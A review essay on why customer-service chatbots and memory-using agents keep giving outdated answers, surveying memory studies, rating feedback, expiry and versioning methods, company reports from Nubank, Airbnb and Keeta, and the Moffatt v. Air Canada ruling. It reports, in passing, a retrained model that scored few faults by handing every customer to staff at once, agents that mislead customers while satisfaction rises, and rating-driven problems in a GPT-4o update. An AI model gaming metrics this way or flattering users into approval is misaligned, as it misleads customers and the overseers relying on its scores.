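Customers often build the old rule into the question, as in "since I have 30 days, can I post it after my holiday?" *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of this kind with 400 invented users whose circumstances had changed without their saying so directly. For example, one user cycled to work and later mentioned a broken leg. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 92% of the time if asked about it directly, but objected only 30% of the time if the question assumed that nothing had changed. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 35% and 2%.

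Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the ordinary models, 55.2%, and newer models may well do better. A policy change should also be easier to handle than a broken leg, because the company announces it. Still, the gap between 92% and 30% suggests that asking a chatbot directly about the returns policy is a poor test of what it tells customers who think the old policy still applies.

Chao and colleagues traced some of the failures to the way memory systems store updates. When new information arrived in one of these systems, LightMem, its search found the matching old entry 60.5% of the time. But the model marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory.

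### Stored successes that agents repeat

An agent that stores its past work tends to copy it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on computer networks. Before each task, the agent read one to four similar tasks from its memory, along with the answers it had given. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the new answer resembled the stored answer.

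Whether this helped depended on what the agent stored:

| What went into memory | Health records, correct | Driving, successful | Network attacks, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

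Storing every answer was worse than storing none, because the agents copied their own mistakes and then stored the copies. To check this, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving task, replacing each stored answer with the correct path. When the agents stored everything, the gap between the original and corrected runs widened as the tasks went on.

Users play no part in this feedback loop. The paper describes the strictest filter as human evaluation, but the researchers simulated it by comparing each answer with the known solution, so it relies on verified outcomes. The language model's approval is closer to a customer's thumbs-up, since both the model and the customer can be wrong. Filtering by the model's approval improved the health-records agent a great deal but left the driving agent performing worse than it had with its starting memory.

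The experiment also covers only answers that were wrong from the start. Xiong and colleagues changed the mix of tasks partway through some runs, but they never changed the correct answer to a task. Even their strictest filter would have let the 30-day answer into memory in May.

In *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer does change. A simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each task and stored the choices that worked. Partway through, the simulation switched which tool it accepted, and the agent was not told. During the switch, an agent that kept every stored success did worse than one with no memory, getting 21.0% of tasks right compared with 30.9%.

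Replacing old records with newer ones made no difference in this test because the agent saved only successes. It kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it never produced a new success to overwrite the old one. A shop that stores only well-rated replies could get stuck in a similar way.

*TEPA* takes a record out of use once it starts to fail, which raised success during the switch to 95.0%. The set-up partly explains this result, since fixed programs made all the choices without a language model. Results were nearly identical in a second version, where the programs worked on real data files.

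Repeating past successes is useful as long as the rules stay the same, for example until a bank changes a fee. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a banking agent a memory and told it after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory, and once it had solved a task, it succeeded on the next attempt 88% of the time.

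### Does approval itself keep old answers in use?

There is very little direct evidence that user approval makes outdated answers last longer. No published experiment seems to have stored answers because users approved of them, changed the rule behind those answers, and then compared how long they lasted with and without the approval. The closest studies each lack part of this design. Shao and colleagues' refund agent learned from customers' scores, but its policy stayed the same. In *TEPA*, the rule changed, but the agent learned from verified successes. Tablan and colleagues name a customer's confirmation as one real-world equivalent of their success signal, but in their experiment the signal came from a check of the bank's database, and the policies did not change.

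Approval may also matter less than the shop example suggests. Similarity search ranked the outdated fact first for more than half of Murshed's questions without using any ratings, and a model trained on old text may output "30 days" whether or not users liked that answer.

Approval could still delay the discovery that an answer is out of date. The removal rule in *TEPA* shows how. It drops a record if the record's estimated success rate falls below 30%, where the estimate is:

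(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The shop's old answer has 800 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so it would need 1,669 failures in a row to fall that low. The rule therefore also drops a record if fewer than 34% of its recent results were successes, which can happen after as few as three results. If the shop checked answers against its policy, every 30-day answer after 1 June would count as a failure, and the rule would soon drop the record. If it counted thumbs-up instead, the recent success rate would still be about 80%, and the record would stay indefinitely.

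That calculation is an inference from a published rule and invented ratings, but it would not be difficult to test. Researchers could run the simulated shop twice with customers who don't know about the change, letting ratings influence the stored replies in only one run, and count how many customers the chatbot misinforms in each run after 1 June.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date removes a stored answer after a fixed time, however popular the answer is, but that time is hard to choose. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) collected web results for about 8,000 questions and fetched the pages again at intervals of up to a week to see which had changed. They then simulated systems that reuse earlier results.

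With a simple expiry time for each type of question, 14.9% of reused results were out of date after 24 hours. Estimating each result's risk of being out of date from its age and the type of question reduced this to 3.3%, and a small trained model reduced it to 0.1%. These two methods also saved 97–98% of searches, compared with 72% for the simple expiry times. A result counted as out of date if the page's main text had changed at all. When a language model checked a sample of the changes, only about a third affected the answer.

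The simpler of the two risk estimates treats answers as decaying at a steady rate:

chance that an answer is out of date = 1 − 2^(−1.5 × age / half-life)

For company and policy facts, Mansoor and colleagues estimated a half-life of 16 days. They allowed a stored answer to be reused only while the chance that it was out of date was at most 10%, or for about 39 hours. A shop using the same settings could keep promising 30 days only until the evening of 2 June. It would lose this protection if it extended a stored answer's life each time somebody clicked thumbs-up.

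### Dates and version labels

Showing the model a date beside each fact takes little effort and can work very well. In Murshed's test, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.7% to 98.3% when the memory had kept every version. But the newest statement in that test was always the correct one. If a chatbot gives a customer the outdated answer "30 days" on 10 June and stores the conversation, that answer will have a later date than the new policy. The label should give the date of the policy behind an answer, not the date of the chat.

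A label also helps only if the search uses it. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, correctly marked most of the old facts in Murshed's test as no longer valid, but its default search did not use the marks. Qwen answered 59.3% of questions correctly from the default results and 89.3% when valid facts came first. Full version histories can also reduce accuracy. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared labelled versions of each fact with a plain written history. The labelled versions gave fewer correct answers, 72 out of 81 against 79, because they put the old values back into the model's input.

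Tracking how documents change can make answers about them much more accurate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a system called VersionRAG that does this and answered 90% of questions about the documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

### Overwriting and deletion

Overwriting removes the conflict if the system can identify when two statements concern the same fact. Murshed made this harder by using short forms of names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. Overwriting by exact name had put the current fact first on 97.2% of questions, but this fell to 16.9% with short names. Matching short names to full ones, both when storing facts and when searching, raised it to 83.1%. A shop's customers are at least as inconsistent in their wording, and may ask about "returns", "refunds" or "sending it back".

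Automatic deletion can also remove too much. One method in the same study had a language model review the stored facts nearest to each new one. With GLM-4.6 as the reviewer, Qwen answered 98.0% of questions correctly. With Qwen as the reviewer, the memory no longer returned any version of 13% of the facts, because Qwen had also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention.

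Deleting records based on their results has the same weakness as storing them on that basis. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor answers. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged those answers against known solutions, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype to handle changes that nobody states outright. As each new piece of information arrives, it selects which older memories to retire. The prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. A later method from Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, scored 73.6%. In that method, a model proposes what has changed, and ordinary code checks that the new evidence is more recent.

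Some systems rely on people to report what is out of date. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes software that looks for corrections in ordinary conversation and uses them to repair an assistant's memory. This suits personal facts, which users know best, but not a shop's returns policy. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which staff and AI tools review failed conversations and update the knowledge base. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that FAQ articles may lag behind policy, but do not measure how long outdated ones stay in use.

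Unlike most of these systems, a shop knows which rule changed and when. It could label every stored reply, memory record and article with the policy version it relies on, then on the morning of 1 June withdraw everything based on the old version, before any customer complains. Murshed tested a similar but idealised memory, in which every fact had a correct label and new versions overwrote old ones. Qwen answered 98.5% of questions correctly from it. Staff would still have to sort older, unlabelled material by hand, and the model's weights would still bias it towards answering 30 days.

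## Reports from customer-service systems in operation

Companies usually judge a customer-service chatbot by three measures. The satisfaction score comes from the ratings customers give after a conversation. The resolution rate, also called the self-service rate, is the share of requests the chatbot settles without human help. The escalation rate is the share of conversations the chatbot passes to staff. A wrong answer can improve all three. If a customer believes the shop's outdated 30-day answer, the company records a satisfied customer, a resolved request and no escalation.

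Between October 2025 and October 2026, four companies described how feedback changes their systems: Airbnb, the bank Nubank, a financial trading platform, and Keeta, the overseas food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Employees wrote or co-wrote all four accounts, and each company saves money if its system works.

### Satisfaction and self-service at Nubank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests of five AI agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users. Right after a conversation, the bank asks customers how likely they are to recommend the service, and their answers produce a transactional net promoter score (tNPS). Such scores conventionally subtract the percentage of unhappy respondents from the percentage of enthusiastic ones, so they run from −100 to 100.

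| Agent's subject | Change in tNPS, in points | Change in self-service rate, in points | tNPS compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Overdue debt | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product questions | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

The card-delivery agent could track a card and order a replacement, while the earlier version it was compared with could only look up articles and transfer customers to staff. Much of the gain may therefore come from the new agent being able to do what customers wanted.

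Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can raise satisfaction at the expense of self-service. In an invented example, 80 customers with easy requests give an agent a tNPS of 60, and 20 with hard requests give it −20, for an overall score of 44. If the agent hands the hard requests to staff, its score rises to 60 although its answers are no better. A company that also tracks the self-service rate would notice, because that rate would fall by 20 points. But if an agent misled customers convincingly, both measures would rise and the company would miss the problem.

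As a further check, Nubank's analysts label conversations for particular faults, such as failing to replace a card, and the bank tunes language-model judges to apply the same labels. On conversations held back for testing, four of these judges agreed with the analysts 73–89% of the time. The team uses the judges' scores to discard weak versions of the chatbot and releases the others to 1–5% of customers at first.

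Among the card-delivery versions that Nubank released, those with fewer labelled faults also had higher tNPS. The two best versions cut the average fault rate by 20–25 points and raised tNPS by 37. This is good evidence that satisfaction can rise with quality when customers can see whether they got help. It is less reassuring for overdue debt, where tNPS rose most, because customers can tell at once whether the agent was kind but may not know whether a better repayment plan was available.

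The bank changes its agents' instructions in response to these results and does not report training a model on customer ratings. Approval therefore affects later answers mainly through the choice between versions. Gupta and colleagues don't say how many conversations the gains are based on, or measure how many live answers were correct.

### When support staff give the feedback

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which a language model drafted two replies and a member of the support staff picked the better one. That person also recorded whether they used it and why, which of the retrieved articles were relevant, and what information was missing. Forty people labelled more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each, without falling behind colleagues who did no labelling. Airbnb could then retrain its models in weeks instead of the three months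 it had taken before.

Retraining on labels from live work raised the share of drafts that reviewers found factually correct and in line with policy from 85.1% to 88.2%. Retraining on labels that Airbnb had collected the old way, from logs and simulations, raised it to 86.8%. The gain from the live labels was only 1.4 points larger, although they were available much sooner.

A smaller comparison shows that staff preferences can mislead too. When the team trained the model only on which draft staff preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the sources it cited and those that people cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferences where staff had also adopted the draft, helpfulness was lower, at 0.718, but citation overlap rose to 0.137. Staff seem to have been more careful when deciding what to send to a customer than when choosing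 which draft they liked.

Reviewers compared the staff's labels with what staff had told the customer. For missing information, the two agreed 76.5% of the time when staff filled in the label during the case, and 63.9% when they did so afterwards. The delay made almost no difference for the other labels. A company that wants to find gaps in its articles should probably ask employees about them while the case is still open.

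Staff can look up a policy, which few customers will do, but an employee who missed the June announcement would still approve the 30-day answer. The pilot was short and covered only English-language support. Zhao and colleagues leave measuring customer satisfaction for later work, and they worry that staff would tire of labelling.

Wu and colleagues also use support staff to improve a chatbot, on a financial platform where customers ask about topics such as trading fees and frozen withdrawals. When the chatbot passes a conversation to an employee, the employee sees the question, the attempted answer and up to 50 FAQ entries that the search found. If the right entry was ranked too low, the employee selects it, and that choice becomes training data for the ranking model. If no entry covers the question, the case goes to the people who maintain the FAQs. Conversations never change an FAQ or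 a rule directly, so a customer who thanks the chatbot for a wrong answer can't cause that answer to be added to the FAQs. The team also tests each update on old conversations before applying it.

This process is better at finding missing articles than outdated ones. Much of the labelling starts with an escalation, and a customer who accepts an outdated answer doesn't ask for a human. The main test can also miss outdated answers, because reviewers judged each answer against the platform's own FAQs. If an FAQ listed an outdated 30-day period, a chatbot that repeated it would pass.

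On that test, every reply was acceptable in 86.5% of 200 conversations before the team retrained both the ranking model and the model that chooses the final answer, and in 92.5% afterward. After launch, reviewers rated 89.52% of 1,508 conversations with the new system as accurate, compared with 79.00% of 1,508 with the platform's older one. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points rather than by random assignment, so differences in their questions may explain some of the gap.

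### How Keeta confirms a fault

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, and the only one with results for several rounds of retraining. It describes the customer-service agent at Keeta, which delivers food in Brazil, Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and four other Gulf states. The agent looks up orders, issues refunds and compensation, and passes some customers to staff. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Keeta wanted to replace with a cheaper model of its own. Keeta's staff and university researchers first trained Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with 31 billion parameters, to imitate past conversations. They then trained each new version on the failures of the one before.

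They decided against using satisfaction as the reward. Ratings are rare and come only at the end of a conversation, so they don't identify the reply that went wrong. Ratings also reflect things the agent can't control, such as a late courier, the refund policy or the food. The company also can't collect customer ratings for conversations it replays or simulates.

A language model from outside the company inspects Keeta's conversations around the clock. Low satisfaction, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can make a case more suspicious, but none counts as proof of a fault. The inspecting model must cite evidence from the conversation, the order records, the results of the agent's actions or the policy. A separate reviewer then challenges its analysis. Neither is given the name of the model that wrote the replies or the scores from earlier checks. Keeta treats cases with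 incomplete evidence as inconclusive and doesn't train on them.

The inspector also examines some borderline and low-suspicion cases, because otherwise it would keep finding the kinds of fault it can already detect. These cases also offer the best chance of catching a wrong answer that pleased the customer.

Jiang and colleagues describe two refund requests from Saudi Arabia that show how far a customer's reaction can differ from the verdict on the agent's response. In the first, a customer had cancelled an order because the courier was late, and complained repeatedly about not getting the money back. The agent never gave a refund status, and it displayed an order from the wrong restaurant. But the system hadn't identified the customer's order, so the policy allowed the agent only to ask the customer to choose one. The displayed order was a suggestion for the customer to confirm or reject.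 The reviewer sent the first analysis back, then agreed that the agent had acted correctly.

In the second case, a customer had paid for a dessert order that the restaurant never confirmed. The agent reported on an order from another merchant, delivered three days earlier. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction but displayed the wrong order again. The customer then clicked to confirm that order and wrote "Yes." The agent took this as confirmation and passed the customer to a human without ever checking the dessert order. The inspection found a fault. A system that learned from customers' reactions could easily have classified both cases the opposite way, counting the first customer's frustration as failure and the second customer's "Yes" as success.

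After confirming a fault, Keeta checks whether the model, the policy text, a tool or the inspection itself caused it. In the dessert case, for example, one of the agent's tools had also kept returning the wrong order. Keeta uses only the model's own errors as training data, and if the policy text is wrong, it corrects the text.

### Judging each answer by its own policy

Keeta's agent receives the current policy as part of its input, and the inspector judges each failure by the policy in force at the time. Keeta also keeps the policy text with each training example. A shop that did the same could keep using its May examples after the policy changed. Those examples would train the model to answer "30 days" when its input contains the May policy, and June examples would train it to answer "14 days" under the June policy. If this works, the model learns to follow the policy it is given rather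 than memorise either number.

This approach is a sensible way to avoid training on outdated approval, but Jiang and colleagues say they have argued for its benefit without measuring it. They haven't tested whether one version of the model can follow several versions of a policy. They also haven't measured how well a released model follows a policy that changes after its training, or how long a change takes to reach an updated model.

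### Five rounds of retraining

For each of the model's errors, an outside model (GPT-5.6 Sol in the published set-up) writes the smallest correction to the first wrong step, and the correction must pass an independent check. A frozen copy of Keeta's own model then receives the diagnosis and the correction, while the model being trained answers the original message again without them. Training moves that answer towards responses to which the frozen copy assigns a high probability. The last round used only 280 corrections.

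Every new version has to pass three checks before it replaces the current one:

1. It handles 559 simulated cases built from the current policy. A case counts as passed only if the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the order records in the right state, so this is a verified outcome. The inspection process then searches the same conversations for faults. The average of the two scores must be at least as good as the current version's.
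2. It serves some live customers while GPT-5.4 serves others, and Keeta compares their satisfaction scores, meaning the share of ratings with four or five stars. The company also watches the escalation rate, but gives it less weight because passing a customer to staff is sometimes the right decision.
3. A person approves the release.

| Version | Period of live use, 2026 | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4, in points |
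|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 July–11 August | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| After round 1 | 11–18 August | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| After round 2 | 18–27 August | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| After round 3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| After round 4 | 10–24 September | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| After round 5 | 5–15 October | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | (comparison) | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

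Confirmed bad cases fell from about 36 of the 559 to 11. Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error, but a rough calculation that treats the versions' results as independent suggests that chance alone would hardly ever produce such a fall. The round 1 drop of about 12 cases is much less certain, since chance would produce one that large roughly one time in eight.

The 1.97% rate counts only cases that the inspection confirmed as bad, so it isn't the share of customers whom the agent failed. The final version failed 33 of the simulated cases, three times as many as the inspection confirmed as bad. Cases that the inspector never examined closely or couldn't settle don't count as bad, so Jiang and colleagues describe the rate as a cautious lower bound. They haven't yet compared it with the judgments of human annotators in the languages Keeta serves.

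The comparison with GPT-5.4 also gives Keeta's model an advantage, because Keeta trained it to correct the kinds of fault that this inspection process finds, then used the same process to score it. The scored cases were different from the training cases, but GPT-5.4 had not been trained this way. GPT-5.4 still passed more of the simulated cases, and the two models' combined scores were almost equal, at 96.07 and 96.10.

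Matching GPT-5.4 was enough for Keeta, because replacing it completely would cut the cost of each service order by 70.5%, not counting research and extra staff, and the median reply arrived 27.7% sooner.

### Fewer faults and a wider satisfaction gap

Round 1 cut confirmed bad cases from 6.42% to 4.35%, but the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. The ratings are too sparse to conclude that customers disliked the more correct agent.

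Jiang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the first gap, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the second gap has the same standard error, the 3.4-point change between the two gaps has a standard error of about 3.0 points. Chance alone would produce a change that large about a quarter of the time, and more often if the second period had fewer ratings, as it probably did, being shorter. The figures are fairly good evidence that the round 1 version satisfied customers less than GPT-5.4 did, but weak evidence that it satisfied them less than its predecessor did.

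The mix of customer requests may also have changed. Each version ran at the same time as GPT-5.4, so a week of bad weather or a software fix would affect both, but a change in the mix could still alter the gap between them. In the final period, Keeta's model was 5.9 points ahead on complaints about food quality and 3.3 points behind on refunds. If those were the only two subjects, and refunds went from 30% of conversations to 70%, the gap would move by 3.7 points without any change in either model. The differences by subject are based on few ratings, so this calculation only shows how large the effect could be.

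The two measures also cover different conversations. The bad cases come from a fixed set of simulated requests, and the satisfaction scores come from real customers who chose to leave a rating. A model could produce fewer bad cases without improving on what those customers cared about. Some of them may have preferred the earlier version, for example if the new one was less likely to promise compensation that the policy forbade. Jiang and colleagues don't report anything that would show whether they did.

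Keeta still used the version that trailed by 8.0 points in satisfaction as the starting point for round 2. A company that selected versions by ratings alone might well have gone back to the earlier one. The paper gives no minimum satisfaction score for a release, so it is unclear how poor the result of an online comparison would have to be for Keeta to stop a release.

By the last two rounds, satisfaction was about level with GPT-5.4's. The final lead was 1.7 points (p = 0.47), and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 3 points behind to 6 points ahead.

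### Why the model did not collapse

Keeta's model learned from its own conversations for five rounds without collapsing, unlike some of Kongsilp's shopping agents. Jiang and colleagues credit two practices: they use evidence from outside the model to establish faults, and they keep a fixed set of tests separate from the training cases. They also limit how many examples of the same common failure enter each round, so that a few frequent complaints don't dominate. They train the model to reproduce its own behaviour after reading a correction, so most of what it already does stays the same.

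The team tested the last of these explanations by training the round 4 version on the same corrections with two ordinary methods. When trained to imitate the corrected replies, it called tools without stopping, and the team abandoned it after one case. When trained through DPO to prefer each correction to the original error, it began handing customers to a human in its first reply and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Yet its rate of confirmed bad cases was 1.88%, slightly lower than the rate for the version Keeta released, because an agent that hands over immediately has little chance to make a mistake. The problem was visible in Keeta's combined score and would also be visible in the escalation rate.

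All three methods used the same verified corrections, so accurate feedback alone was not enough to keep the model stable. The experiment didn't include a model trained on customer ratings, so it can't show that ratings would have done worse. Five rounds over eleven weeks also can't rule out a slower decline. The tests cover only the current policy and would miss some kinds of forgetting.

Keeta's process also depends heavily on the outside model, which finds the faults, identifies the component responsible and writes the corrections. Jiang and colleagues chose an outside model because one that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its own errors. But if the outside model consistently misses some kind of fault, Keeta's model will never learn to avoid it. This is a realistic worry, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that model judges often failed to recognise a repair that users had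 asked for. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the outside model's mistakes carry over into training, but they don't report how often it identifies the right component. They also haven't measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones.

### Harm and liability

According to *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, all ten of the largest American commercial banks were using chatbots. One estimate put the saving at about $0.70 per conversation. Customers complained of wrong information and of "doom loops", in which the chatbot kept repeating itself and offered no way to reach a person. If a bank counts every conversation not passed to a person as resolved, a customer who gives up in a doom loop raises the bank's self-service rate.

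One customer complained that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute over a charge and give a credit within 48 hours. Neither happened, and a second chat led to the same promise and result. It is unclear whether software or people wrote the messages. The customer could discover the failure only by checking the account later, so a rating at the end of the first chat might have been favourable.

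The CFPB warned that banks could be liable under consumer finance law when a chatbot gives inaccurate information or fails to recognise a dispute, although its report created no new obligations. Many of the chatbots it covered chose from preset replies, so they could give a wrong answer to every customer who asked without learning from users.

In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the claim of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the week, but the airline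 refused the request.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Rivers rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

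Moffatt relied on the answer when buying the tickets and would probably have rated it well that day. Air Canada admitted that the wording was misleading only in February 2023, after Moffatt had sent it a screenshot, and then made a note to update the chatbot. The error lasted a long time after Moffatt acted on it, but nothing in the ruling suggests that user approval kept it in place. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The answer may have been a mistake in a script, a leftover from an older policy or something a language model made up.

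Neither the ruling nor the CFPB's report links any wrong answer to earlier customers' approval, and the four companies describe no such incident in their own systems. The closest public case is the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI believes user ratings contributed to the problem. To show that ratings contributed to a wrong answer from an airline's or a shop's chatbot, an investigator would need the answer's history, its ratings, and evidence that those ratings led the company to keep or repeat it. Rivers needed none of this to hold Air Canada liable, so a dispute like Moffatt's is unlikely to expose a feedback loop even if one exists.
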